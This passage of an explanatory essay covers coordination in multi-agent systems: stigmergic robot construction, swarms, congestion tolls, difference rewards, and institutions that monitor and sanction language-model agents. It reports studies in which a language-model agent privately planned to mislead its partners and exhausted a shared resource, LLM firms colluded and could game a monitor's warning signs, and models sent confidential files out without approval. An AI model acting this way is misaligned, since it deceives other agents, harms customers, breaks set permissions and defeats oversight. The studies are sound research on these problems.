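| 2 | site 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | site 2 | 1, 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | site 4 | 1, 2, 1, 1 |
| 5 | site 3 | 1, 2, 2, 1 |

The second robot comes to site 2 first, but it is not allowed to build there because site 3 is still lower. If it built there, site 2 would be two bricks high next to bare ground, and no robot could get down the other side.

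Each robot in this example responds to what earlier robots have built, without exchanging messages with them. This kind of coordination, in which agents react to changes others made to a shared environment, is called stigmergy, and termites use it to build mounds. Litter influences passers-by in much the same way, except that nobody designed their response.

TERMES robots have some global information. Each carries the plan of the whole structure and counts the sites it has passed since the seed, so it can always determine its position. This lets the robots put a step exactly in the middle of a wall, which Yamins and Nagpal's agents could not do.

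Werfel and colleagues proved that robots following these rules will always complete the structure, however many robots there are and whichever routes they take. Part of the proof shows that they cannot reach a deadlock, in which the structure is unfinished but the rules forbid building at every unfinished site. In a deadlock, each unfinished site would be blocked by a neighbour that is also unfinished. A blocking neighbour further along the arrows is lower than the site, and one further back is at the same height. Moving from each site to the neighbour blocking it therefore never leads upward. Because the arrows form no loops and the structure has a finite number of levels, this chain of sites must end. It can only end at a site where the rules allow building, so a deadlock is impossible.

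The team had three physical robots and 48 bricks. In two demonstrations, the three robots worked without an error, adding nine bricks to a partly built castle in 23 minutes in one and placing 16 bricks in 31 minutes in the other. In a longer test, a single robot built the same three-brick staircase ten times in four hours, but the researchers had to correct some small errors by hand, and six times they had to put the robot back on the ground and reset it. The causes included dust on a sensor, a communication failure inside the robot and a fall from the structure. People also had to supply the bricks one by one and change the batteries. These problems do not contradict the proof, which assumes that robots can climb and place bricks without mistakes, but a large building site would need robots that can recover from such mistakes on their own.

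More robots can save a lot of time. *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2011) estimates building times for an earlier version in which all robots follow a single path. For 100 bricks, a path of 19 sites and a round trip of 50 steps to fetch a brick, its formula gives roughly 6,900 steps for one robot. A hundred robots in an unbroken line would need about 150 steps if they never got in each other's way. According to Harvard SEAS's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* (2014), a central controller can make a group more efficient and help it recover from problems, but it becomes harder to operate as the group grows. Nagpal suggested in that article that the best system may eventually be something between central and decentralized control.

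### Swarms without a map

*Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm of Anonymous, Homogeneous, Non-Communicating, Reactive Robots* (Coppola, Guo and colleagues, 2018) shows how simulated robots can form a desired shape without a map. The robots have no memory, send no messages and see only their nearest neighbours, though they all know which way is north. The designer works out what each robot would see in the finished shape and gives every robot the full set of these views. A robot stays where it is if what it sees matches one of them. Otherwise it moves at random, as long as the move cannot cause a collision or split the swarm.

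The designer then has to show that the views can fit together only as the desired shape, and that the swarm can always reach that shape from its starting arrangement. The views serve the same purpose as Yamins and Nagpal's list of accepted neighbourhoods. Coppola and colleagues found conditions for the second requirement that involve only the local views, so checking them takes no longer for a large swarm than for a small one.

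Checking that the shape is unique takes more computation. With 10 possible views, there are 92,378 combinations of views to consider for 10 robots and about 10 million for 20 robots. Each combination may also allow several arrangements in space.

In a simulation on a grid, the swarm formed two triangles and a hexagon in every run, although it sometimes needed a great many moves. Restricting the allowed moves made the triangles much faster to form but the hexagon impossible, as the theory predicted. The proof assumes that only one robot moves at a time. A more realistic simulation with continuous movement relaxed this assumption. Four robots formed a triangle in all 50 trials, and nine robots did so in 49. In the remaining trial, two robots started moving at almost the same time and the swarm split in two.

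The proof also assumes that the swarm starts in one piece, that the number of robots exactly matches the shape, and that their sensors make no errors. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require a fixed number of robots. The robots have no assigned places in the shape, so if some fail, the others spread out to fill the gaps, and the size of the shape adapts to the number of robots. The evidence includes simulations and indoor and outdoor flights with real quadrotors.

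### What the guarantees assume

Proofs of this kind depend heavily on every agent following its rule. In the rule for the pattern 10, for example, each agent takes the opposite of the state on its left. If the third of six agents always shows 0, the line settles at 100101 instead of 101010. Four agents are then in the wrong state, although only one broke the rule.

A TERMES robot also relies on the others having the same program, because it looks only at neighbouring sites and uses the shared building rules to infer from them where more distant bricks are. In an open system, a newcomer with a different program could unintentionally make this inference wrong. The system can cope with a person adding or removing bricks during construction only if the changes are consistent with the building rules.

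Self-interest creates a further problem, because the compiler produces correct instructions but gives no one a reason to follow them. Suppose the robots belong to rival firms, and the client pays for each brick laid. A firm could earn more by programming its robot to drop each brick at the first place it can reach and hurry back for another. In the four-site example, its robot would put a second brick on site 2 too early, and the other robots could not remove it.

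The designer must also be able to write down the target in advance, as a set of acceptable arrangements or a plan of final heights. This is reasonable for a wall but much less so for a market, where trading never reaches a final arrangement and the traders may disagree about what a good one would be.

The impossibility results depend less on obedience. Whatever their motives, agents that all respond identically to the same local view cannot reliably divide a long line in half. But many social problems would pass the test of local checkability. If people all along a street find the ground around them clean, the whole street is clean, and nobody has to count anything. A designer could easily write a suitable rule, such as carrying an empty cup to the next bin that has room, but getting people to follow it is difficult.

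## Can incentives align self-interested agents with the common good?

Castelfranchi saw two ways to make an agent serve a group. One is to reward or penalise its actions, and the other is to design it with motives that favour others. A café that charges a deposit on every cup gives even customers who don't mind litter a reason to return it. Customers who hate litter would return the cup without a deposit. Incentives are often the only option in an open system, where other people write most of the agents.

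Theorists predict the effect of incentives by looking for an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as mutual defection is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules and payments that will lead self-interested agents to produce it. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the police and the courts as everyday examples, since they change what people stand to gain from violence. Yamins and Nagpal's compiler specifies what each agent does, whereas a mechanism sets only the payoffs and lets the agents choose their actions.

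### A new road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered that adding a road to a network can make every trip take longer. The version in Easley and Kleinberg's *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (2012) has 4,000 drivers going from A to B, either by a northern route through C or a southern route through D. Each route has a narrow link, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide link, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow link comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route.

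At equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route, and every trip lasts 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the authorities open a free road from C to D that takes no time to drive. A driver can take the northern narrow link to C, cross to D and finish on the southern narrow link. The first driver to try this needs only about 40 minutes, so others follow, and both narrow links fill up. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow link takes 40 minutes, which is still less than 45. So everyone ends up using both narrow links, and every trip takes 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. Everyone would save 15 minutes if all the drivers ignored the new road, but no driver can bring that about alone.

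*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) mentions observations of the paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) shows that selfish driving adds at most a third to the lowest possible total travel time if there are many drivers and the delay on each link grows linearly with traffic. The loss can be much larger if delays rise more steeply, as they do on a road close to its capacity.

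### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

The lowest possible average in Braess's network is slightly below 65 minutes, because it helps if a few drivers use the new road. Let x be the number of cars on each narrow link. Then 4,000 − x cars use each wide link, and the total travel time in minutes is

T(x) = 2 · x · (x/100) + 2 · 45 · (4,000 − x).

The total is lowest where its slope, x/25 − 90, is zero, which gives x = 2,250. Then 500 drivers take the new road and 1,750 take each of the old routes. Each narrow link now takes 22.5 minutes, so the trip lasts 45 minutes by the new road and 67.5 by either old route. The average is about 64.7 minutes.

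Without a toll this would not last, because everyone on an old route could save more than 20 minutes by switching. Each additional car on a narrow link delays every other car there by a hundredth of a minute. With 2,250 cars on the link, that adds up to 22.5 minutes of other people's time, which drivers have no reason to consider. A marginal-cost toll charges them for it. If the toll on each narrow link is worth 22.5 minutes to a driver, the three routes become equally attractive:

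| Route | Drivers | Travel time | Toll | Time plus toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,750 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 90 |
| South | 1,750 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 90 |
| By the new road | 500 | 45 | 45 | 90 |

The toll on each link is the number of cars on it in the best traffic pattern, multiplied by the delay one more car causes each of them. Roughgarden traces the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920 and the proof that it works to a 1956 book.

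However, the tolls leave drivers worse off unless the money is returned to them, for example as an equal payment to every driver. Counting the toll, each trip now costs the equivalent of 90 minutes, up from 80 when the new road was free. The tolls average about 25.3 minutes' worth per driver, so refunding them brings the average cost down to 64.7. *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) proves that in every network with linear delays, marginal-cost tolls without a refund do not make drivers better off.

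The authorities can avoid this problem by charging 25 minutes' worth for the new road and nothing elsewhere. Nobody then uses the new road, so nobody pays, and every trip takes 65 minutes again. Closing the road would have the same effect. Cole and colleagues showed that with linear delays and no refunds, tolls can never do better than removing the right links. In this network, the full system of tolls and refunds saves each driver an average of 19 seconds compared with closing the new road. With other kinds of delay, tolls can be far more effective than closures.

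All these calculations assume that drivers value their time equally, which Cole and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Suppose the toll on a narrow link is €4.50 because most drivers value a minute at 20 cents. To someone who values a minute at 40 cents, that toll is equivalent to only 11.25 minutes. If 1,000 drivers value their time that highly, all of them will take the new road, twice as many as should.

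### Making the group's result each agent's own

The drivers in Braess's network reach a bad equilibrium quite reliably because they are playing a potential game. In a potential game, whenever any one agent changes its action, a single quantity called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's own cost.

The potential of a road network is the sum of the delays that cars would meet on entering each link one after another. For the commuters with two equal roads, every 50 cars add a minute to the trip. With 600 cars on A and 400 on B, a driver who moves from A to B cuts her trip from 22 minutes to 18.02. The potential loses the 22-minute delay of the 600th car on A and gains the 18.02-minute delay of the 401st car on B, so it falls by 3.98 minutes, the same amount that she saves.

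Every move that helps the driver who makes it also lowers the potential. There are a finite number of ways to distribute the drivers, so such moves must eventually stop at an equilibrium. In this example, that takes 100 moves. The argument requires drivers to move one at a time, which is why the commuters who all reacted to the same congestion report could keep switching roads forever.

The drivers jointly minimise the potential, which is different from their total travel time. When the new road opens in Braess's network, their moves lower the potential from about 220,000 minutes to about 160,000, but their total travel time rises from 260,000 minutes to 320,000.

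A designer who controls the agents' rewards can correct this by paying each agent a difference reward, which is the group's result minus what the result would have been without that agent's contribution:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ)

Here G measures how well the group does, a lists everyone's actions, and a₋ᵢ is the same list without agent i's action. Agent i can't affect the second term, so if a different action raises its reward by 5, it also raises the group's result by 5. The group's result is therefore the potential of the game, with the sign reversed because agents now try to raise it.

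In the public goods game in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten agents decide how many of their tokens to put into a shared pool. The pool triples in value, and the agents divide it equally. An agent that contributes one token gets 0.3 back, so it loses 0.7 while the group gains 2. A selfish agent therefore contributes nothing. With difference rewards, the same agent would earn 2 for each token it contributed, so it would contribute all of them.

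The marginal-cost toll works like a difference reward. Taking one car off a narrow link with 2,250 cars saves its driver the trip and saves the other 2,249 drivers a hundredth of a minute each. The toll charges the driver for the delay she causes the others, so she takes it into account along with her own travel time.

Rewarding every agent with the whole group's result would also align their interests, but agents would find that reward hard to learn from. One driver's reward would depend on the choices of 3,999 others, so she could hardly tell whether her own choice had helped. Subtracting the result the group would have had without her removes most of that noise.

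To calculate difference rewards, the designer must measure the group's result, observe what each agent did, and work out what would have happened without that agent. The last part is easy on a road where delay depends only on the number of cars. It is much harder when ten programs write a report together, because nobody knows what the report would have looked like without one of them. The calculation also assumes that the other nine would have done the same work, when one of them might have done the missing program's share.

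### What incentives cannot guarantee

A group can get stuck at a poor outcome even with perfect difference rewards. These rewards ensure that an agent gains whenever it can improve the result alone, but some improvements require several agents to change together. Roughgarden describes a triangular network with four drivers, each of whom can take a direct link or a detour through the third corner. Their delays add up to 4 if all four go directly and 10 if all four take the detour, but no driver on the detour gains by switching alone. Difference rewards would not rule out the worse outcome, because no driver can lower the total by switching alone either. Either of two drivers could switch without raising the total, and another driver could then lower it, but neither of the two has a reason to go first.

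The payments can also exceed what the group produces. Suppose a bicycle is worth 60 to its owner and 100 to a buyer, so selling it creates a gain of 40. The sale needs both of them, so each has a difference reward of 40. To pay these rewards, the designer must charge the buyer 60, give the seller 100 and find the missing 40 elsewhere.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that better design cannot remove this problem. A buyer has a reason to understate what the bicycle is worth to her, and a seller has a reason to overstate it. If only they know their own valuations, and it is uncertain in advance whether a sale is worthwhile, no mechanism can achieve all of the following:

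- Every worthwhile sale takes place.
- Both traders take part voluntarily.
- Nobody has to put in money from outside.

If each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, the best mechanism without a subsidy allows a sale only when the buyer's valuation is at least 25 higher than the seller's. A buyer who values the bicycle at 80 could not buy it from an owner who values it at 60. On average, the mechanism loses about 16% of the possible gains from trade.

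Incentives also work only on agents that want what the designer is offering. If a delivery company reimbursed its vehicles for tolls and judged them only by speed, their navigation programs would take the new road whatever the toll. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) asked what the best congestion charges for self-driving cars would be, and whether a navigation app could improve traffic while remaining in every driver's interest to use. Both were open questions at the time.

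Finally, the agents may never reach an equilibrium. Sometimes none exists when each agent must choose one action rather than randomize. Roughgarden gives an example with four routes and two companies, one with twice as much traffic as the other. When the large company uses route 2, the small one does best on route 4. The large one then prefers route 3, so the small one switches to route 1, and the large one returns to route 2.

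Agents can also miss an equilibrium that does exist. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) put 18 agents running GPT-4o, now an old model, in a small Braess network for 40 rounds. At equilibrium all 18 take the new link, and each pays 360 instead of the 300 that everyone paid before the link opened. The average number who took it ranged from 4.7 to 17.7, depending only on how the prompt described earlier rounds. Human subjects in a 2009 experiment averaged 14.8.

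Agents came closest to equilibrium when they received a short summary, saw only their own past choices and learned how much they had lost by not taking the best route. That made them more predictable but not better off, since the equilibrium in this network is bad. Even when the new link was closed, agents did not reliably split evenly between the two old routes. Only about 15% of agents that received full transcripts took the less crowded route, compared with about 40% of those that received summaries and the 50% expected at equilibrium.

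*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) studies simpler programs that learn by trial and error in a Braess network. Collusion would be welcome there because drivers who jointly avoid the new road all get home sooner, whereas collusion between pricing algorithms harms customers.

### A planner that learns the incentives

A designer who cannot calculate the right incentives in advance may be able to learn them. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) adds a planning program to games between two simple learners. Each learner adjusts a single number that sets its probability of cooperating, which starts at 25%. After each round, the planner can give each learner a bonus or a fine of up to 3 points, based on what both did. Before any bonus or fine, mutual cooperation earns each learner 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1.

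The planner tries to maximise the players' combined score, not counting its own bonuses and fines. These payments can therefore affect the score only by changing what the players learn, and thus how they play later. So before adjusting the payments, the planner estimates how each player will update its probability of cooperating, and how that update will affect the combined score.

The researchers tried this on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. In Chicken, a player gains by defecting only if the other player cooperates, and in Stag Hunt only if the other defects. The table shows the probability that both players cooperate after 4,000 rounds without the planner, after 4,000 rounds with it, and after another 4,000 rounds with the planner switched off.

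| Game | Without planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The planner succeeded in all three games, but its success lasted only in Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium there, so players needed no help to keep cooperating once they had reached it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players went back to defecting once defection gave them a higher payoff again. A temporary subsidy is therefore a reasonable way to move a group from a bad equilibrium to a good one, but it can't sustain an outcome that agents still have an incentive to abandon.

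Permanent incentives need not be expensive, however. The planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to fining defection once cooperation was common. By then almost no one defected, so it hardly ever had to impose a fine. An institution that fines rule-breakers can be cheap for the same reason.

These results depend on how much the planner knows. In the main experiments, it had access to the learners' internal workings and could calculate exactly how they would change. When it had to estimate this from their play, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average payment per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31 points. Baumann and colleagues point out that agents may have reasons to hide how they work. A planner in an open system would probably have to rely more on estimates, with agents far more complicated than these.

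### Building in concern for others

A driver who cared about other people's time as much as her own would behave as if she were paying the marginal-cost toll. She would need no toll booth, refund or monitoring, but she would still need to know how many people she was delaying.

Agents that learn only from their own rewards are unlikely to develop such motives. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) uses a game in which a donor can give up some of its own reward to provide a larger benefit to someone else. Giving only lowers the donor's immediate reward, so the donor learns to stop. Researchers have therefore tried giving agents a dislike of inequality, letting them make gifts, or adding some agents that always cooperate.

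*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that other rational agents will exploit an agent that cooperates unconditionally. It aims to train language models that cooperate but stop when there is evidence that their partner doesn't. This also gives partners an incentive to cooperate, because they lose the model's cooperation if they defect.

Language models already have social tendencies when a designer starts using them, and these vary widely between models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with people in the Prisoner's Dilemma. People cooperate in about 20% to 50% of cases, but every model either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) also found a split between egoistic and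 altruistic models, which persisted when the researchers varied the prompt. More reasoning doesn't necessarily make models more cooperative. According to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games.

A cooperative model may also cooperate when it shouldn't. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models in a game about a shared risk. Each of six players starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses everything with a known probability.

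When disaster is likely, the group does better if it reaches the target. At a risk of 90%, players keep 20 each if everyone contributes 20, but can expect to keep only 4 each if no one contributes. Both outcomes are equilibria, so self-interest alone doesn't determine which one the group will reach. A habit of contributing one's fair share leads the group to the better outcome, which may be the best argument for building in such a habit.

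At a risk of 10%, however, players who contribute nothing can expect to keep 36, so paying the fair share costs each of them 16. Four of the five models paid roughly the fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, when contributing could only lose them money. Several models correctly identified which strategy paid better at a given risk but went on contributing about the same amount. Telling them that only their own payoff mattered reduced most of the contributions at zero risk. But only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to paying the fair share at high risk.

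The models were no better at adapting to their partners. When the researchers grouped a model with five programs that never contributed, the group could not reach the target, so anything the model contributed was wasted. A self-interested player would have contributed nothing, but no model did this consistently. That makes the models easy to exploit, though in this case their partners gained nothing from the contributions.

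A single selfish agent can do more damage when the others share a resource that it can use up. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) trained copies of a language model on invented documents about people who use AI. In one set of documents, most users wanted to help others, and in another, most wanted to exploit them. In each run, one trained agent joined four others that could normally manage a shared resource sustainably. With an agent trained on the documents about exploitative users, all 15 groups used up the resource before the 12 simulated months were over. In every one of these runs, that agent had privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. With an agent trained on the documents about helpful users, 14 of 15 groups lasted all 12 months.

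Built-in motives can also change without anyone intending it. In the same study, the model's beliefs about users shifted even when the exploitative documents made up only 1% of the training text. A designer who relies on good motives therefore has to recheck them after each round of training.

Whether cooperative agents survive also depends on how their operators choose which ones to keep. In Huynh and colleagues' game, the player who contributes least always earns more than the others in the same group, unless disaster is certain. Suppose a shortfall brings a 90% risk of disaster, and five players contribute 20 units each while the sixth contributes 18, leaving the pool 2 units short. On average, the sixth player will keep 2.2 units and the others 2.0, although all of them would have kept 20 if the sixth had also contributed 20. An operator who looked only at this group and copied its highest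 earner would copy the agent whose low contribution caused the shortfall.

Huynh and colleagues simulated such selection using the payoffs from their experiments. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high. Agents that contributed less still earned more than their own partners, but they now also competed with agents from groups that had reached the target.

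## What can imposed rules and institutions achieve?

Incentives change what each action is worth to an agent but leave the choice to the agent. Whoever runs the environment where agents interact can also set rules about what they may do there.

### Barriers and norms

A barrier makes an action impossible, while a norm only forbids it. A concrete divider down the middle of a road is a barrier against driving on the wrong side, and a painted line is a norm. The divider stops every driver, including drunk ones and those who don't know the rules. But it also stops an ambulance that needs to get around a traffic jam, which a painted line would not.

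Barriers are often easy to impose in a multi-agent system, because the agents can act only through software that the designer controls. For example, a marketplace can reject any order larger than the trader's balance. But the software must be able to recognise the unwanted action before it takes effect. If it can, a barrier is usually the better choice when a single violation would do lasting damage and there are few good reasons for exceptions.

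Many unwanted actions are harder to recognise. For example, two sellers who stay out of each other's markets place only ordinary orders. The marketplace can forbid, watch for and punish the arrangement, but it has no particular order to block.

Barriers also cannot impose duties. A concrete divider, for example, can't make a driver stop to help after an accident. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing "Norms". Norm Internalization and Processing*, objected to treating norms only as a way of ruling out actions, because norms also give people new goals, such as stopping to help.

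In *Engineering Social Order*, Castelfranchi had already argued that rules and security devices must be combined with a more socially oriented approach. Barriers alone would keep order only if designers could foresee every harmful action, including those of agents that others write later. A written rule won't by itself constrain an agent that doesn't know it, doesn't see that it applies or has no reason to follow it.

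### Traffic laws for robots

Around 1990, a project at Stanford planned to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) used this project in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* to illustrate a general problem. No single person could program all the robots, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might do little else.

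Their solution was a social law, a set of restrictions fixed in advance that limits every agent's actions but still lets each agent reach its goals. "Keep to the right" is an example. Each programmer gives up some options and in return can rely on how the other robots will behave. Unlike the TERMES robots, which all ran the same program, these robots need to share only the law.

Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out traffic laws for robots on a grid with n rows and n columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. A robot moves at most one site per time step and receives new destinations at unpredictable times. Two robots collide if they occupy the same site.

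Their first law works even for robots that can't see each other. Every robot must keep moving along the same closed route, which goes up the rightmost column and then winds back down through the rest of the grid, left along one row and right along the next. The robots never collide because they all move around the route in the same direction at the same speed. But a robot whose destination is just behind it must travel almost the entire route, which takes 999,999 steps on a grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns.

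The second law is much faster, but each robot must be able to see the sites next to it. Simply giving way to traffic from the right would not work. If four robots reached a crossing from four sides at once, each would wait for the one on its right, and none would ever move. The law instead has these rules:

- Some rows and columns are one-way main roads, with directions alternating from one road to the next. They divide the grid into square blocks.
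- At a junction, the first robot to arrive goes first. If there is a tie, the robot travelling along a column goes first.
- A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it enters the block that contains its destination.
- Inside the block, it drives to the end of the bottom row and waits there for a set time. It then takes a shortest path to the opposite corner, passing through its destination on the way, and leaves by a fixed exit.

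The last rule prevents collisions inside a block. All the robots there take a shortest path to the same corner, so a robot that entered earlier is always closer to the corner than one that entered later, and the two can never be on the same site.

If a trip would take t steps on an empty grid, this law guarantees at most about t + 2n steps. On the grid with 1,000 rows, a trip of 1,000 steps takes at most about 3,000. The proof leaves out terms that become negligible on large grids, and it assumes that the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n, about 30 here. A robot spends much of the delay waiting inside the block, where it can switch off its engine, so it uses hardly any extra energy.

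The wait is unnecessary if robots can stop and start with little delay. If the first step after a stop takes 1.5 times as long as a normal step, trips without the wait take only about 1.5t. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that making robots accelerate quickly may be more important than giving them a sophisticated way to communicate.

### How hard is it to find a useful law?

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these traffic laws by hand, and asked whether a computer could find such laws. In their general model, a law states which actions are forbidden in which situations. The designer lists the situations that agents may need to reach, such as being at a particular site. A law is useful if an agent can get from any listed situation to any other by a legal plan that is certain to work, whatever the other agents do within the law. Each additional ban makes the other agents more predictable but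 leaves each agent fewer actions to plan with.

Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. A computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially long in the worst case. The proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a problem about laws. In this problem, actions come in opposite pairs, and each action has the desired effect only if the law bans its opposite. The designer must choose which action in each pair to ban so that an agent can still complete every stage of its task. With 100 pairs, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of bans.

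This is less discouraging than it sounds, because a designer has to find the law only once. Fast methods also exist for some special cases, including agents made up of a few components, such as a robot's position, orientation and arm, if only a few laws affect each component. *On the Automatic Synthesis of Social Laws for Mobile Robots* (Benyitzhak and Tennenholtz, 1997) presents an algorithm that generates useful traffic laws for grids with obstacles, provided that no single site connects two otherwise separate parts of the grid.

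All these results assume that every agent obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open what happens if some don't. Under their first traffic law, one robot that stops will cause a collision, because the robot behind it can't see it.

### Electronic institutions

An electronic institution is software that sets the rules by which agents interact and applies them while the agents are running. It can do this without information about the agents' internal workings. The designer specifies the roles agents can take, the stages of their interaction (called scenes), and the messages each role may send in each scene.

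An online auction, for example, might have one scene for registration, one for bidding and one for payment. During bidding, buyers may send only bids higher than the current one, and sellers may send nothing. The software discards all other messages, so this part of the institution is a barrier. The software can't ensure that a buyer has enough money, so the duty to pay remains a norm. The institution has to detect when a buyer fails to pay and respond, perhaps by keeping a deposit or excluding the buyer from the next auction.

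The rules may also need to change, so *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) uses one model to specify a regulated multi-agent system and another to describe how it operates and evolves.

Enforcement depends on monitoring, which is difficult in an open system because the institution can observe only part of what agents do. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) call this a persistent bottleneck. They built an electronic institution for language-model agents and tested whether it could stop the agents from colluding.

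### Policing a market

The test used a Cournot market, in which firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, could each make the same two goods. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based the market on an earlier study in which each good's price was 100 minus half its total output. One firm could make the first good for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse.

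With these numbers, the firms earn more if each makes only its cheaper good and leaves the other good to its rival:

| | Competition (equilibrium) | Divided market |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each good | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price of each good | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit per firm per round | 1,444 | 1,800 |

A firm could gain another 200 in a single round by also making 20 units of its rival's good. But the rival might respond by doing the same, and both would lose the benefits of their arrangement. The firms can maintain this arrangement without communicating, as some pricing algorithms do.

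Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, each firm's prompt contained a written prohibition. In the third, a monitoring program looked for four warning signs:

- The firms change their output in the same direction at the same time.
- Their outputs stay unusually similar for several rounds.
- One firm dominates the market for a good.
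- A firm concentrates on one good.

A second program applied sanctions, starting with a warning. Fines then rose from 35% of a round's profit to 75% and finally 100%, with a minimum of $200. The last resort was suspension, for example for five rounds. Firms could earn credits toward lower fines by returning to more competitive behaviour. All the rules were public, and the institution never changed a firm's chosen output directly.

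Sanctions deter a firm that cares only about profit if

p · S ≥ gain from colluding,

where p is the probability that the institution catches and punishes the firm, and S is what the punishment costs it. In the example, colluding adds 356 to a firm's profit each round. The lowest fine takes 35% of 1,800, or 630. If the institution catches the firm half the time, this costs an average of 315 per round, so collusion still pays. The next fine is 1,350, which costs an average of 675 and makes collusion unprofitable.

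Each regime had 90 runs, and in each run one of three models played against either a copy of itself or one of the other two. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), according to how much one firm dominated each good and how much each firm specialised, compared with the competitive equilibrium. Complete market division counts as severe.

| Regime | Runs with severe collusion | Average level |
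|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written prohibition | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 5.6% | 1.82 |

Monitoring and sanctions reduced the average level in all six pairings of models. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. Under it, the average fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

The institution had to intervene often, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the threat of punishment was seldom enough by itself. Firms also received a notice every round listing what the institution was monitoring and how to regain good standing. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from this advice and how much from the fines.

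Success is also hard to measure because two of the institution's warning signs, domination of a good and specialisation, were also the measures of collusion. A firm could therefore improve its score just by avoiding those signs. If both firms cut their output of both goods by the same percentage, prices would rise but neither measure would change. Total profits did fall by 16%, but part of that fall was the fines themselves, so customers may have gained less than the fall in severe collusion suggests.

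### When a written rule is enough

Abdullah X (August 2026) found in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* that written rules can work much better elsewhere. A language model working for one organisation had a confidential file and a task that needed a specialist. Sending the file to an outside specialist was worth 10 points, or 9 if the model first got the required approval. Keeping the work inside the organisation was worth between 2 and 10 points.

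Four models each handled 96 cases under each set of rules. Without a rule, they sent a file out improperly in 46 of the 384 cases. A short written rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed one reduced it to zero. The best barrier also reduced it to zero, but one that relied on a less dependable record of permissions let through 22 violations.

With the detailed rule, the models never tried to send the file improperly. With the best barrier, they tried in 51 cases, and the software stopped them every time. It then let them choose another action, and they still completed the task properly in 44 of the 51 cases, so a barrier doesn't have to stop useful work.

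The results likely differ partly because the detailed rule specified exactly what was forbidden, and legal alternatives were available. In the Cournot market, competing cost a firm about a fifth of its profit, and it was harder to tell which output would break the rule. The studies also used different models.

Even with zero violations in 384 cases, the true violation rate could still be almost 1%. At that rate, a million cases would produce nearly 10,000 violations. A designer who cannot tolerate that many should use a barrier, even if the written rule appears to work.

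Stating a rule can also have side effects. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and none could get more than 30. Among agents that needed less than 30, revealing this limit increased requests for exactly 30 from 0 to 7 out of 256 when the agents served their own interests, and from 2 to 16 when they were supposed to serve the group. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced these requests to zero in both cases.

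### The same traders under different rules

Even rules that forbid very little can strongly affect the result. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the same traders in a small market and changed only how they traded. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade once per period. The largest possible total gain was 70 + 45 + 5 = 120, from three trades.

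Chupilkin tested four language models, now about a year old or more, under five sets of rules. Each combination of model and rules had ten markets of five periods each, for a total of 1,000 periods.

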